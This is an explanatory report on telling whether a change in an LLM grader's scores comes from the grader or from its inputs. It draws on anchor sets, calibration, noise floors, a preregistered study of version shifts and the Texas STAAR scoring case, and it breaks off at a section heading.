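# Telling a change in an AI grader from a change in what it grades

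## Why a change in the average score is ambiguous

An AI grader is a model that reads a piece of work and returns a score or verdict. Most newer graders are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The operator writes a prompt with instructions and a marking scheme, adds the item to grade, and uses a small program (a parser) to extract the score from the model's reply. Older essay-scoring engines are trained to imitate the marks people gave to a few thousand sample answers.

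School authorities use AI graders on essays. In the preprint *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested graders of machine-learning research proposals. In another preprint, *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used AI graders to rate online-shopping chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a grader whose verdict determines whether the explanation of a recommendation is shown to the user as written, revised first, or withheld.

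Teams usually summarize these scores as an average, such as a weekly pass rate. Li (2026), in the preprint *Who Drifted*, describes the common arrangement, in which a dashboard shows the rolling mean and an on-call team gets an alert when it falls. The team then has to work out whether the product got worse or the grader changed. If it guesses wrong, it may roll back a healthy product or let a real fault reach users.

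Texas ran into this problem in December 2023, when it first used an automated engine, on a limited basis, to score written answers on its STAAR school tests. The number of zeros went up. The state education agency gave two reasons, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Most students who take the December tests are retaking them after a low score. The agency had also redesigned the test in 2023, so that an answer without coherent structure or evidence could now earn a zero, whereas in December 2022 only a missing answer did. Both the students and the engine differ if the results are compared with a spring test under the new rules, and both the rules and the engine differ if they are compared with December 2022. One district, Lewisville, also saw many more zeros among students taking the test for the first time that December. That weakens the retaker explanation for Lewisville, but its superintendent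 still could not determine whether the problem was the test question or the scoring system.

### What can change behind a fixed name

In this report, a grader is a model together with its prompt, its settings and the system that serves it, since all of these can affect the score. A grader's response function is the rule that maps an item to a score. This rule may involve chance, so the same essay could usually get a 3 but occasionally a 4. The input mix is the distribution of items the grader receives in a given period.

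Commercial models often have two names. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to one fixed version, while the bare name gpt-4o is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of bad practice in software that calls language models, warns against using the bare name because the model's weights (its learned parameters), the provider's prompts and its safety filters can then change without notice. Even a version name gives limited assurance, because the vendor can update what it serves under that name (Zhang and Esposito, 2026, *Reliability of AI Agents*, working paper).

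A vendor can update a model in many ways. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation (training one model to imitate another), a new system prompt and more reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell from outside how often such updates happen. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They compared the probabilities of the first fragment of each reply over time and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The changes remain unconfirmed because some of the providers they contacted never answered and others would not share details. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new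 hardware, and a small shift in these probabilities may not change any grades. Still, the result shows that an unchanged model name does not prove the grader is the same.

A grader can change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the company's serving system that degraded the replies of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different version of the service, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If someone had used Sonnet 4 as a grader in that hour, the wrong servers would have scored roughly one item in six, even though the model name and prompt were the same. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

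The operator can also change the grader without changing the model, by editing the prompt, the randomness setting or the parser. In the preprint *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate a verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their parser recorded the verdict "A" whenever it could not read a first-round reply, and they did not log how often that happened. They therefore declined to attribute the gain to the debate.

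On the input side, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* lists the catalog, the recommendation algorithms and the users as things that keep changing. Topics vary with the season. The system being graded changes too, often because its owners are trying to improve it, and a real improvement counts as an input change.

A **grader change** means that the same item would now get a different score on average, or a different spread of scores. An **input change** is a change in the mix of items being graded, including a real change in the quality of the system under evaluation. The first definition includes spread because a grader can get worse in ways that the mean doesn't show. When Zhang and Yang replaced one open model with its next version, the mean score rose, but the more serious change was that the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

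### One fall in the average, several causes

Sort the items into types. Write *p* for the share of items that belong to a type, and *m* for the mean score that the grader gives to items of that type. The average score is the sum, over all types, of share times mean:

average score = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*m*ₖ

Suppose a grader passes or fails a chatbot's answers. It passes 80% of answers to easy questions and 40% of answers to hard ones. If the two types arrive in equal numbers, the overall pass rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. Some time later, the overall pass rate is 52%.

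Suppose half the answers were to easy questions and half to hard ones, with pass rates of 80% and 40%, and the average score has since fallen from 60% to 52%. Users may have started to ask harder questions. If 30% of the answers are now to easy questions and 70% to hard ones, the old pass rates give an average of 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. Or the mix may have stayed the same while the pass rates fell to 72% and 32%, as they would under a stricter grader, which gives 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 32% = 52%. A smaller change in the mix combined with a smaller fall in the pass rates could also produce 52%. The two kinds of change can also offset each other and leave the average where it was.

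| | Easy / hard share | Pass rate, easy | Pass rate, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 / 50 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Harder questions | 30 / 70 | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Lower pass rates | 50 / 50 | 72% | 32% | 52% |
| Half of each change | 40 / 60 | 76% | 36% | 52% |
| Easier questions, lower pass rates | 70 / 30 | 72% | 32% | 60% |

In the last row, the average stays at 60% even though the grader has become 8 points stricter on every type of answer. An operator who investigates only when the average moves would miss this change.

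Recording the type of each answer makes the separate columns visible, which helps a good deal with the "harder questions" row. It does not identify the cause in the "lower pass rates" row, because pass rates of 72% and 32% could come from a stricter grader or from an unchanged grader scoring a chatbot that had become worse at both easy and hard questions.

### Why more scores of the same kind cannot help

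The difficulty has an exact form. Suppose that each score is the quality of the item plus the leniency of the grader in that period:

score = quality + leniency

**Severity** is how low a grader scores relative to a reference, for items of the same quality, and leniency is severity with the sign reversed. If we add any number *c* to the quality of every item in the second period and subtract *c* from the grader's leniency in that period, each score stays the same, because (quality + *c*) + (leniency − *c*) = quality + leniency. But the estimated change in quality between the periods shifts by *c*.

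So if scores fell by 8 points on average, one analyst can hold that quality fell by 8 and leniency stayed put. A second can hold that leniency fell by 8 and quality stayed put. A third may believe that quality *rose* by 10 while leniency fell by 18. All three predict the same data, down to the individual score. (Adding the same *c* to quality in both periods, and subtracting it from leniency in both, would do no harm, since it only moves the zero of the scale and leaves the change alone.)

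Statisticians call a quantity **identified** when the data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it. Here the scores identify the sum of the two changes, −8, but neither change separately. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. With 100 independent answers, the standard error of a pass rate near 52% (the typical size of its chance error) is about 5 points; with 10,000 answers it is half a point. The operator can then be confident that something fell but still can't tell what. Finer statistics don't help either, because the swap leaves every individual score unchanged, and therefore also the spread, histogram and ranking of the scores. The same problem arises with pass/fail verdicts. If a grader passes an item whenever quality plus leniency exceeds a threshold, the swap leaves every verdict unchanged.

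Zhang and Esposito model nearly the same problem for an AI agent that conducts job interviews and the human reviewers who score its recordings. In their model, a score is the agent's reliability, plus a constant for the reviewer, plus noise. The average of a batch therefore includes each reviewer's constant, weighted by the share of the batch that the reviewer scored. If a stricter reviewer joins, the agent appears to get worse even if its reliability hasn't changed.

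### What breaks the tie

Telling a change in the grader from a change in what it grades requires information beyond the scores. Three kinds of information can make this distinction possible, and each depends on an assumption that cannot be checked from the scores alone.

One way to separate the two causes is to have today's grader rescore the answers from the first period. The quality of those answers cannot have changed, so any difference beyond chance comes from the grader. In the example, where the average fell from 60% to 52%, the grader accounts for the whole fall if the old answers now average 52%, and the inputs account for it if the old answers still average 60%. If the old answers now average 57%, the grader accounts for 3 points and the inputs for 5. A fixed collection of items kept for this purpose, often with fixed human labels, is called an **anchor set**. Li has the current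 grader rescore one continuously alongside live traffic. Applying the result to the live average assumes that the grader's scores moved by the same amount on the old items as on the new ones.

Measuring the types of input can also resolve the ambiguity, provided that their relation to the scores is stable. Suppose an operator knows that the share of hard questions rose from 50% to 70%, and can assume that answers to easy and hard questions are each as good as before. The formula then gives the pass rate that the new mix alone would produce, which is 52%. If the observed pass rate is also 52%, the mix accounts for the whole change, and there is no need to suppose that the grader changed. But if the chatbot has become worse at easy questions, the assumption is false, and the operator will wrongly attribute the resulting drop to the grader.

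The remaining kind comes from **overlapping graders**, meaning graders who scored the same batch, or one grader who scored several batches, so that all the scores can be put on one scale. Suppose grader A scores the whole first batch and passes 60%. In the second batch, A scores a random half and again passes 60%, while a new grader, B, scores the other half and passes 44%. The batch average falls to 52%, but A's scores show no decline in the chatbot, and the whole drop comes from B grading more harshly. This conclusion holds only if A's grading did not change between batches.

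In Zhang and Esposito's data, two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, and the trend in raw scores flattened when the stricter one joined. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. The data come from one firm with three reviewers, but the improvement was large enough that an operator would want to know about it, and it did not show in the raw averages.

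Texas has overlapping scores too. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a process in which the engine scores every English-language answer first and people then rescore at least a quarter of them. Comparing the two scores on a random sample of the English-language answers would show whether the engine marks lower than people do. The sample must be random because the agency also sends people the borderline and unusual answers.

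Rescoring on request is much weaker evidence. In spring 2026, schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 reading answers, and it raised more than 13,300 scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). But districts choose which answers to submit, and a review can raise a score but not lower it, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Under those rules, even an unbiased grader with some random error would produce a steady supply of raised scores. People had assigned 42% of the scores that were later raised, so the raises don't show a problem specific to the engine. They don't rule one out either, because people receive the borderline answers, where a second reader is more likely to disagree.

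### Two opposed meanings of "judge drift"

The field's terminology makes this needlessly harder. Many researchers call an AI grader a "judge", and "judge drift" now has two different meanings.

Li uses "judge drift" to mean a change in the grader that gives the same item a different score, for example because a provider ships a new version or someone edits the scoring prompt. Changes in the product cannot cause judge drift, so Li can detect it on an anchor set that the product does not affect.

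Kleinkop and colleagues define judge drift as a loss of agreement between "a fixed judge and the intended human evaluation policy" as the stream of cases changes. For example, a grader might score customer chats for rudeness and agree well with people on the chats its operator tested. If a younger group of customers then arrived with its own slang and jokes, the grader would still give every old chat the same score, but it would be wrong more often because it was never good at grading chats like the new ones.

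This second phenomenon is a **loss of validity**, in which an unchanged grader agrees less with the intended standard because the inputs are new to it. The average score can stay the same, because mistakes in both directions can cancel out.

Confusing a grader change with a loss of validity leads to the wrong test. An anchor set of old items will reveal a grader change but not a loss of validity, because an unchanged grader scores the old items as before. Detecting a loss of validity takes fresh human labels on new items. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes collecting such labels every week on about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer catalog items. But fresh labels alone don't show why people and the grader begin to disagree. The grader may have changed, the items may be new to it, or people may have changed their minds about what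 counts as good. The paper also treats that last change as something to expect. When it happens, the frozen human labels on an anchor set go out of date too.

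## The different ways a grader can change

Zhang and Yang divide grader changes into three kinds. The new version may score every item higher or lower by about the same amount, which moves the **origin** of the scale. It may put the items in a different **order**. It may also lose **resolution**, so that most items get the same score. Simple arithmetic can correct a shifted origin, but not a change of order or a loss of resolution.

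Suppose a grader has scored five research proposals, A to E, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the operator then installs a new version of it. The table shows the old scores and the scores the new version might give under each kind of change.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Proposals scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | D, E |
| Origin shifts | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | C, D, E |
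| Order changes | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | A, C, E |
| Resolution falls | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | B, C, D, E |

The average rises from 5 to 6 in each case, so an operator who sees only the average can't tell them apart. Suppose the operator funds the two best proposals. If the origin has shifted, those are still D and E. If the order has changed, they are C and E, and subtracting a point from every score doesn't put D back in the top two. If resolution has fallen, E still comes first, but B, C and D tie for second place. A fixed pass mark is more easily affected, since at a mark of 6 even a shift in origin lets C pass.

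Kendall's tau is a common measure of how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both versions put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Five proposals make ten pairs. The shifted scores keep all ten in order, so tau is 1. In the row where the order changes, six pairs keep their order and four reverse, so tau is 0.2. (Variants of the measure treat ties differently.)

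### Why calibration repairs only a shifted scale

Zhang and Yang describe a grader with this formula:

score = *g*(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b*)

Each *z* is the grader's assessment of the item on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. The constant *b* raises or lowers the total for every item. The function *g* turns the total into a mark on the scale, and a higher total gets a higher mark.

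Calibration means finding one rule, such as "add 1", that converts old scores into new ones without regrading anything. Such a rule exists if only *b* has changed, because all the totals have moved by the same amount and stayed in the same order. The rule may have to be a curve, because a 9 can't rise much on a scale that stops at 10.

A single rule also converts old scores to new ones if the new version multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, which stretches the scale. Suppose it doubles every score's distance from 5, so that 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The new version is stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, but the same rule converts the scores of both.

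No rule can convert the old scores into the new ones if the weights change relative to one another. Suppose the old version gives soundness and novelty equal weight. Proposal P has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal Q has 4 and 8, so both score 6. The new version gives soundness three quarters of the weight and novelty one quarter, so P now scores 7 and Q scores 5. A rule that uses only the old score must give both proposals the same new score. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the relative weights change and the items are varied enough, some pairs of items will switch order, and no rule that preserves or consistently reverses the order of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to grade the items again.

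A loss of resolution corresponds to a *g* that has become nearly flat over the range where the items lie, so items get the same marks even if their totals differ. Converting old scores into new ones would then only discard distinctions the old version made. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a version or changing how it is used.

### How much a grader disagrees with itself

Before attributing a difference in scores to a new version of a grader, an operator needs to know how much two runs of the *same* version differ. This same-version noise floor depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. For one check in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature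 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text, so in theory it should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying replies. Its main explanation is that servers process requests in groups whose size varies with the load. Group size can affect how the arithmetic is rounded, and a tiny difference can change which fragment ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

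The preprint *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the effect on verdicts. Each of four graders compared the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0. Depending on the grader and the benchmark, the chance that two runs gave different verdicts on a pair ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The disagreements were concentrated in a minority of pairs. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of pairs, but on those pairs two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

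Averages are much steadier than single scores. In *ListQA* (2026), a grader scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for longer pieces of work can be less repeatable. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had graders score each project three times. The three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and matched exactly for only 12% of projects.

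Suppose repeated scores for one item have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between one score from the old version of the grader and one from the new then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, even if the versions are equivalent. A one-point difference on a single item could therefore easily be noise. But if each version scores 48 items three times, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.85 ÷ √144, or about 0.07. An average shift of 0.3 points on those 48 items would stand out, although other items might shift by a different amount.

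Repeating the grading removes only random error. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five verdicts from one small model, but this raised its accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482 because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

To tell whether a new version of a grader ranks systems differently, we also need to know how much rankings vary between runs of the same version. Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, 4.6, rank the same ten chatbots. The rank correlation (tau) between the two versions was 0.78. Between two runs of the same version, it was 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so the change of version added disagreement beyond the noise. Some of the chatbots' answers broke off at a length limit, and the two versions may have penalized this differently.

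### A preregistered test on research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. They preregistered the study, fixing each stage's prompts and main analyses before collecting its scores. They used 348 proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, each with scores from human reviewers. The text of the proposals stayed the same throughout. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 that the researchers call natural. They drew the other 300, the pool, without regard to defects.

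The graders were three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download and keep the weights of these models, so a provider could not have silently updated the graders. The two models in each pair are the same size, except for the Gemma models, which differ slightly.

The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. The last three columns give tau on the pool. Zhang and Yang later had every version score the pool again to measure the noise floor.

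| Version pair | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Old with new | Old with itself | New with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Qwen comes closest to a plain shift of origin. Its new version was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient on both sets, and the two versions' rankings matched almost as closely as repeat runs of the same version did. The paper's main table shows that 37% of the top 30% of proposals changed when the new version took over. Much of that turnover is within the noise floor, since rerunning the same version changed 24% of the list for the old Qwen and 29% for the new one.

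Zhang and Yang also argue that calibration corrects Qwen's average but not its individual scores, because a straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. However, much of that variation was noise, which no conversion could remove. When they measured each proposal's movement twice, the two measurements correlated at only 0.25.

Gemma's movements were far more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the pool that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. Zhang and Yang take this reversal as a sign that the order changed, but a stretched scale would also produce it, and the new Gemma did stretch its scale, since it separated clean from flawed anchors much more widely than the old one. The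 rankings are better evidence of a changed order. Agreement between the versions was 0.51, well below the 0.70 and 0.82 that each reached with itself, and a stretch alone would not cause a drop of that size. Most likely, Gemma both stretched its scale and reordered the proposals.

Mistral's new version lost resolution. As mentioned earlier, it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so 86% of all pairs tied. The gap between its average scores for clean and flawed anchors fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. The fault lay in how it turned assessments into scores, since it still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, distinguished flawed proposals from clean ones better than the previous version had.

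That fault also depended on the prompt's wording and on what the model was grading. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%, though the scores were still less spread out than the old version's. The same model graded 48 pieces of computer code normally, and its most common score made up only 31% of the results.

The paper's main figure for Mistral, that 59% of the top 30% changed, deserves caution. The paper's appendix on repeated scoring implies about 34%. When most proposals tie, which ones make the top 30% depends heavily on how ties are broken. The old Mistral was also so noisy that its repeated scores agreed at only 0.34, which accounts for much of the low agreement between the versions.

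### Poor resolution in other graders

Low resolution affects several models, not just one faulty release. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 models graded solutions to research-level mathematics and gave most of them scores near 10 out of 10, while GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared scores for pairs of answers where one was known to be preferred. One Llama model scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised this to 92.6%, so the model gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs.

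The operator may be able to recover some of the lost detail from the model's probabilities. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and another a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6. Both answers get a 7 if the operator records the most likely score, but they get 7.3 and 6.7 if the operator records the mean. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean often identified the better answer where the most likely scores tied. Using the mean requires access to the probabilities, and it cannot help if the grader gives every item the same probabilities.

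### Whether shared information closes the gap

Two versions might score differently only because one knows more, for example because it has seen the finished paper that grew out of a proposal. Zhang and Yang tested this with what they call an information ladder. At the bottom, both versions saw only the proposal and the marking scheme. On the next rung, both also received the same packet of neutral facts about the proposal. On the top rung they received a short "certificate" listing defects drawn from human reviews. (Mistral skipped the facts.)

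Any extra text can change a score, so each rung had a placebo. The placebo for the facts was a set of general statements about the field that revealed nothing about the proposal, and the placebo for the certificate was a certificate written for a different proposal.

The shared facts did not close the gap between versions, as they should have if a difference in knowledge explained it. They changed it by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Adding a packet affected the gap more than the packet's contents did, since the placebo facts narrowed it by 0.11 for Gemma and 0.17 for Qwen, more than the real facts did, although only the Qwen result was statistically significant.

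In an exploratory comparison on Qwen and Gemma, real certificates narrowed the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than placebos did. A preregistered repeat on Mistral found no benefit, but it used only 33 proposals and its interval ran from −0.49 to 0.33, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

These results count against the idea that simple background facts would reconcile the versions. They are weaker evidence on whether better information would, because a language model wrote the packets and the facts touched on only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had confirmed. Zhang and Yang did not test material written by experts.

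A placebo certificate, which lists defects from someone else's proposal, lowered a clean proposal's score by 0.95 points with the old Qwen but by only 0.30 with the new one. Switching models would therefore shift scores differently for an operator whose items often contain official-looking criticism than for one whose items don't.

The formula given earlier assumes that both versions assess an item's soundness and novelty alike and differ only in how they combine the assessments. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the versions' written explanations for proposals whose scores had changed by at least a point. It judged the substance of the explanations unchanged in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these judgments against human ones, but they suggest that versions often read the same proposal differently. The formula is useful for sorting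 symptoms, but it doesn't identify what happened inside the model.

### Why anchors can mislead about the pool

Gemma became 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the pool, where the interval, from −0.03 to 0.26, includes zero. The two can differ partly because Gemma's shift depended on the quality of the proposal, so its average depends on how many weak and strong proposals a set contains.

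The average shift depends on the mix of proposals, as the shifts on the weak, middle and strong thirds show. If half the proposals in a set were weak and a quarter were in each of the other groups, the average shift would be 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.43, or about 0.24 in the strict direction. If half were strong and a quarter were in each of the other groups, it would be about 0.07 in the *lenient* direction. The same replacement could therefore look stricter to one operator and slightly more lenient to another, so any report of a response effect has to state the input mix.

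Unrepresentative anchors can also make calibration fail. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion on 24 anchors and required it to remove two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma, and for Gemma it made a small gap more than ten times larger, because the old version had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate the line's slope. When they fitted the line on 80 random proposals from the pool instead, it typically removed 81% of the gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma.

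### A 200-call check before switching

Zhang and Yang propose that operators test a new version of a grader on anchors before relying on it. The test uses about 200 calls to answer three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new version stopped telling items apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not deploy it |
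| Have items changed places? | Tau between the versions is lower than either version's tau with itself | Grade the items again, or keep the old version |
| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Calibrate |

They chose these thresholds by convention and wrote them down as a rule only after seeing much of the data, so the rule's success on the three original pairs is weak evidence. They then froze the thresholds for separation and for changed decisions and applied them to a new pair, dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

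GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors. It still separated clean from flawed proposals well, and 12.5% of the accept-or-reject decisions changed at a pass mark of 6. Under the rule, the recommended response was calibration. When Zhang and Yang then had both versions score 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of decisions changed. The anchors understated the shift here but had overstated it with Gemma, so an operator cannot assume that anchors err in one direction. Calibration reduced the changed decisions from 33% to 19%, in a comparison that Zhang and Yang added after the planned analysis. It could not alter which proposals made the top 30%, because it does not change the ranking.

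The question about order is too strict as written. On the anchors, tau between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, below each version's tau with itself (0.89 and 0.92). By the rule in the table, the operator should grade everything again, but the paper recommends calibration for this pair. The same conflict arises for the Qwen pair. The rule calls for regrading in all four pairs whose noise floor Zhang and Yang measured, so an operator who followed the questions in order would never reach calibration for any of them. A usable rule would need a margin that ignores small differences in tau.

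For the healthy open-weight pairs, 16 to 24 anchors nearly always gave the same diagnosis as the full 48, provided the sample was chosen to include both clean and flawed proposals. With eight anchors picked at random, the separation check was impossible in 62% of draws.

### Are newer graders stricter?

The evidence so far shows no general rule for whether changing the model makes grading stricter or more lenient. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than its own. Zhang and Yang also compared two tiers of one DeepSeek generation and found that the more capable V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that three of five version changes made essay grading stricter and two made it more lenient.

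The direction of the change can even differ between tasks for the same pair of graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave chatbot answers an average of 7.64 out of 10 in Ayyagari's tests, against 8.33 from Sonnet 4.5. It was also stricter on Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's data, but slightly more lenient on English ones. Qwen's shift towards leniency on research proposals almost disappeared when Zhang and Yang tested the same pair on computer code. These pairs show that newer graders are not always stricter, but they are too few and too arbitrarily chosen to show which direction is more common.

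Some apparent support for the claim comes from comparisons that change several things at once. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, the recent Claude Opus 5.5 gave first drafts written by the older Haiku 4.5 an average of 2%, while Haiku gave them 54%. But Haiku also belongs to a cheaper tier and was grading its own work. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that changing the model moved its measure of leniency by 23 percentage points on average, but replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one also lowered that measure, from 81% to 52%. An operator who installs a new model and rewrites the prompt on the same day can't tell which change made the scores fall.

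Newer or larger graders don't reliably agree better with people. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets of human judgments. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. No grader was best on every dataset, and neighbouring MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 0.022 on the datasets of paired answers.

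Two versions of a grader can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Suppose both compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and the new version corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes but makes 60 new ones. Its accuracy is unchanged, but 120 verdicts have flipped. The test that Yang and colleagues used checks for an imbalance between corrections and new mistakes, so it would not detect this change. Their results therefore don't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable.

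Changing the grader can also improve it. Among the six open-weight versions that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers on which proposals were sound, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. An operator would have good reason to adopt it, but would still have to regrade the old proposals before comparing them with new ones.

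## Scoring the same items again

Regrading old items is also the most direct way to measure a grader change. In a paired design, the operator has the old and new graders score the same set of items, subtracts each item's old score from its new score, and averages the differences. An essay that got 640 from the old grader and 590 from the new one contributes −50. In the earlier formula, a score is quality plus leniency, so the subtraction removes quality and leaves the change in leniency.

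### How many items to score

The differences vary from item to item, partly by chance and partly because the two graders disagree about particular items. Write *s* for the standard deviation of the differences and δ for the smallest shift that the operator wants to detect. The number of items needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / δ)² ≈ 7.85 × (*s* / δ)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. Suppose essays get marks out of 1,000 and the differences have a standard deviation of 70 points. Detecting a 45-point shift then takes 7.85 × (70 ÷ 45)², or 19 essays. In practice it takes about 20, because the operator has to estimate *s* from the same essays. Detecting a 19-point shift takes about 107 essays.

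Without pairing, an operator needs many more essays. If the scores have a standard deviation of 140 points, comparing one batch scored by the old grader with a different batch scored by the new one takes about 150 essays in each batch to detect the 45-point shift. Even then, the shift could come from differences between the two batches of essays rather than from the change of grader.

### What the comparison takes for granted

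Everything the grader reads about an item has to stay the same, including attachments, reference answers and anything it looks up. If a grader checks explanations against the current product catalog, its input will be different next month if the catalog has changed, even if the explanation hasn't.

The new score also has to be independent of the old one. A cache that returns stored replies to repeated prompts would hide any change in the model behind it. A less obvious problem is a pipeline that shows the grader an item's history. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had graders score unchanged answers from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise independence. The note also contained other details, such as a field for the attempt, so the score may not account for the whole effect.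 Either way, an operator should send anchor items to the grader without their history.

The anchor items also have to resemble current inputs. Otherwise, the shift in their scores will differ from the shift on live items, as it did for Gemma and GPT-5.5.

Human labels are optional if both versions of the grader can score the anchors, because subtracting the same label from both scores doesn't change the difference between them. Labels are needed to tell whether the new version moved towards the intended standard or away from it. Li requires people to label the anchors before monitoring starts, keeps the anchors out of the data used to calibrate the main monitor, and checks the gap between scores and labels with a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data. The gap is informative only while the human standard stays the same.

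### An audit of twelve essay graders

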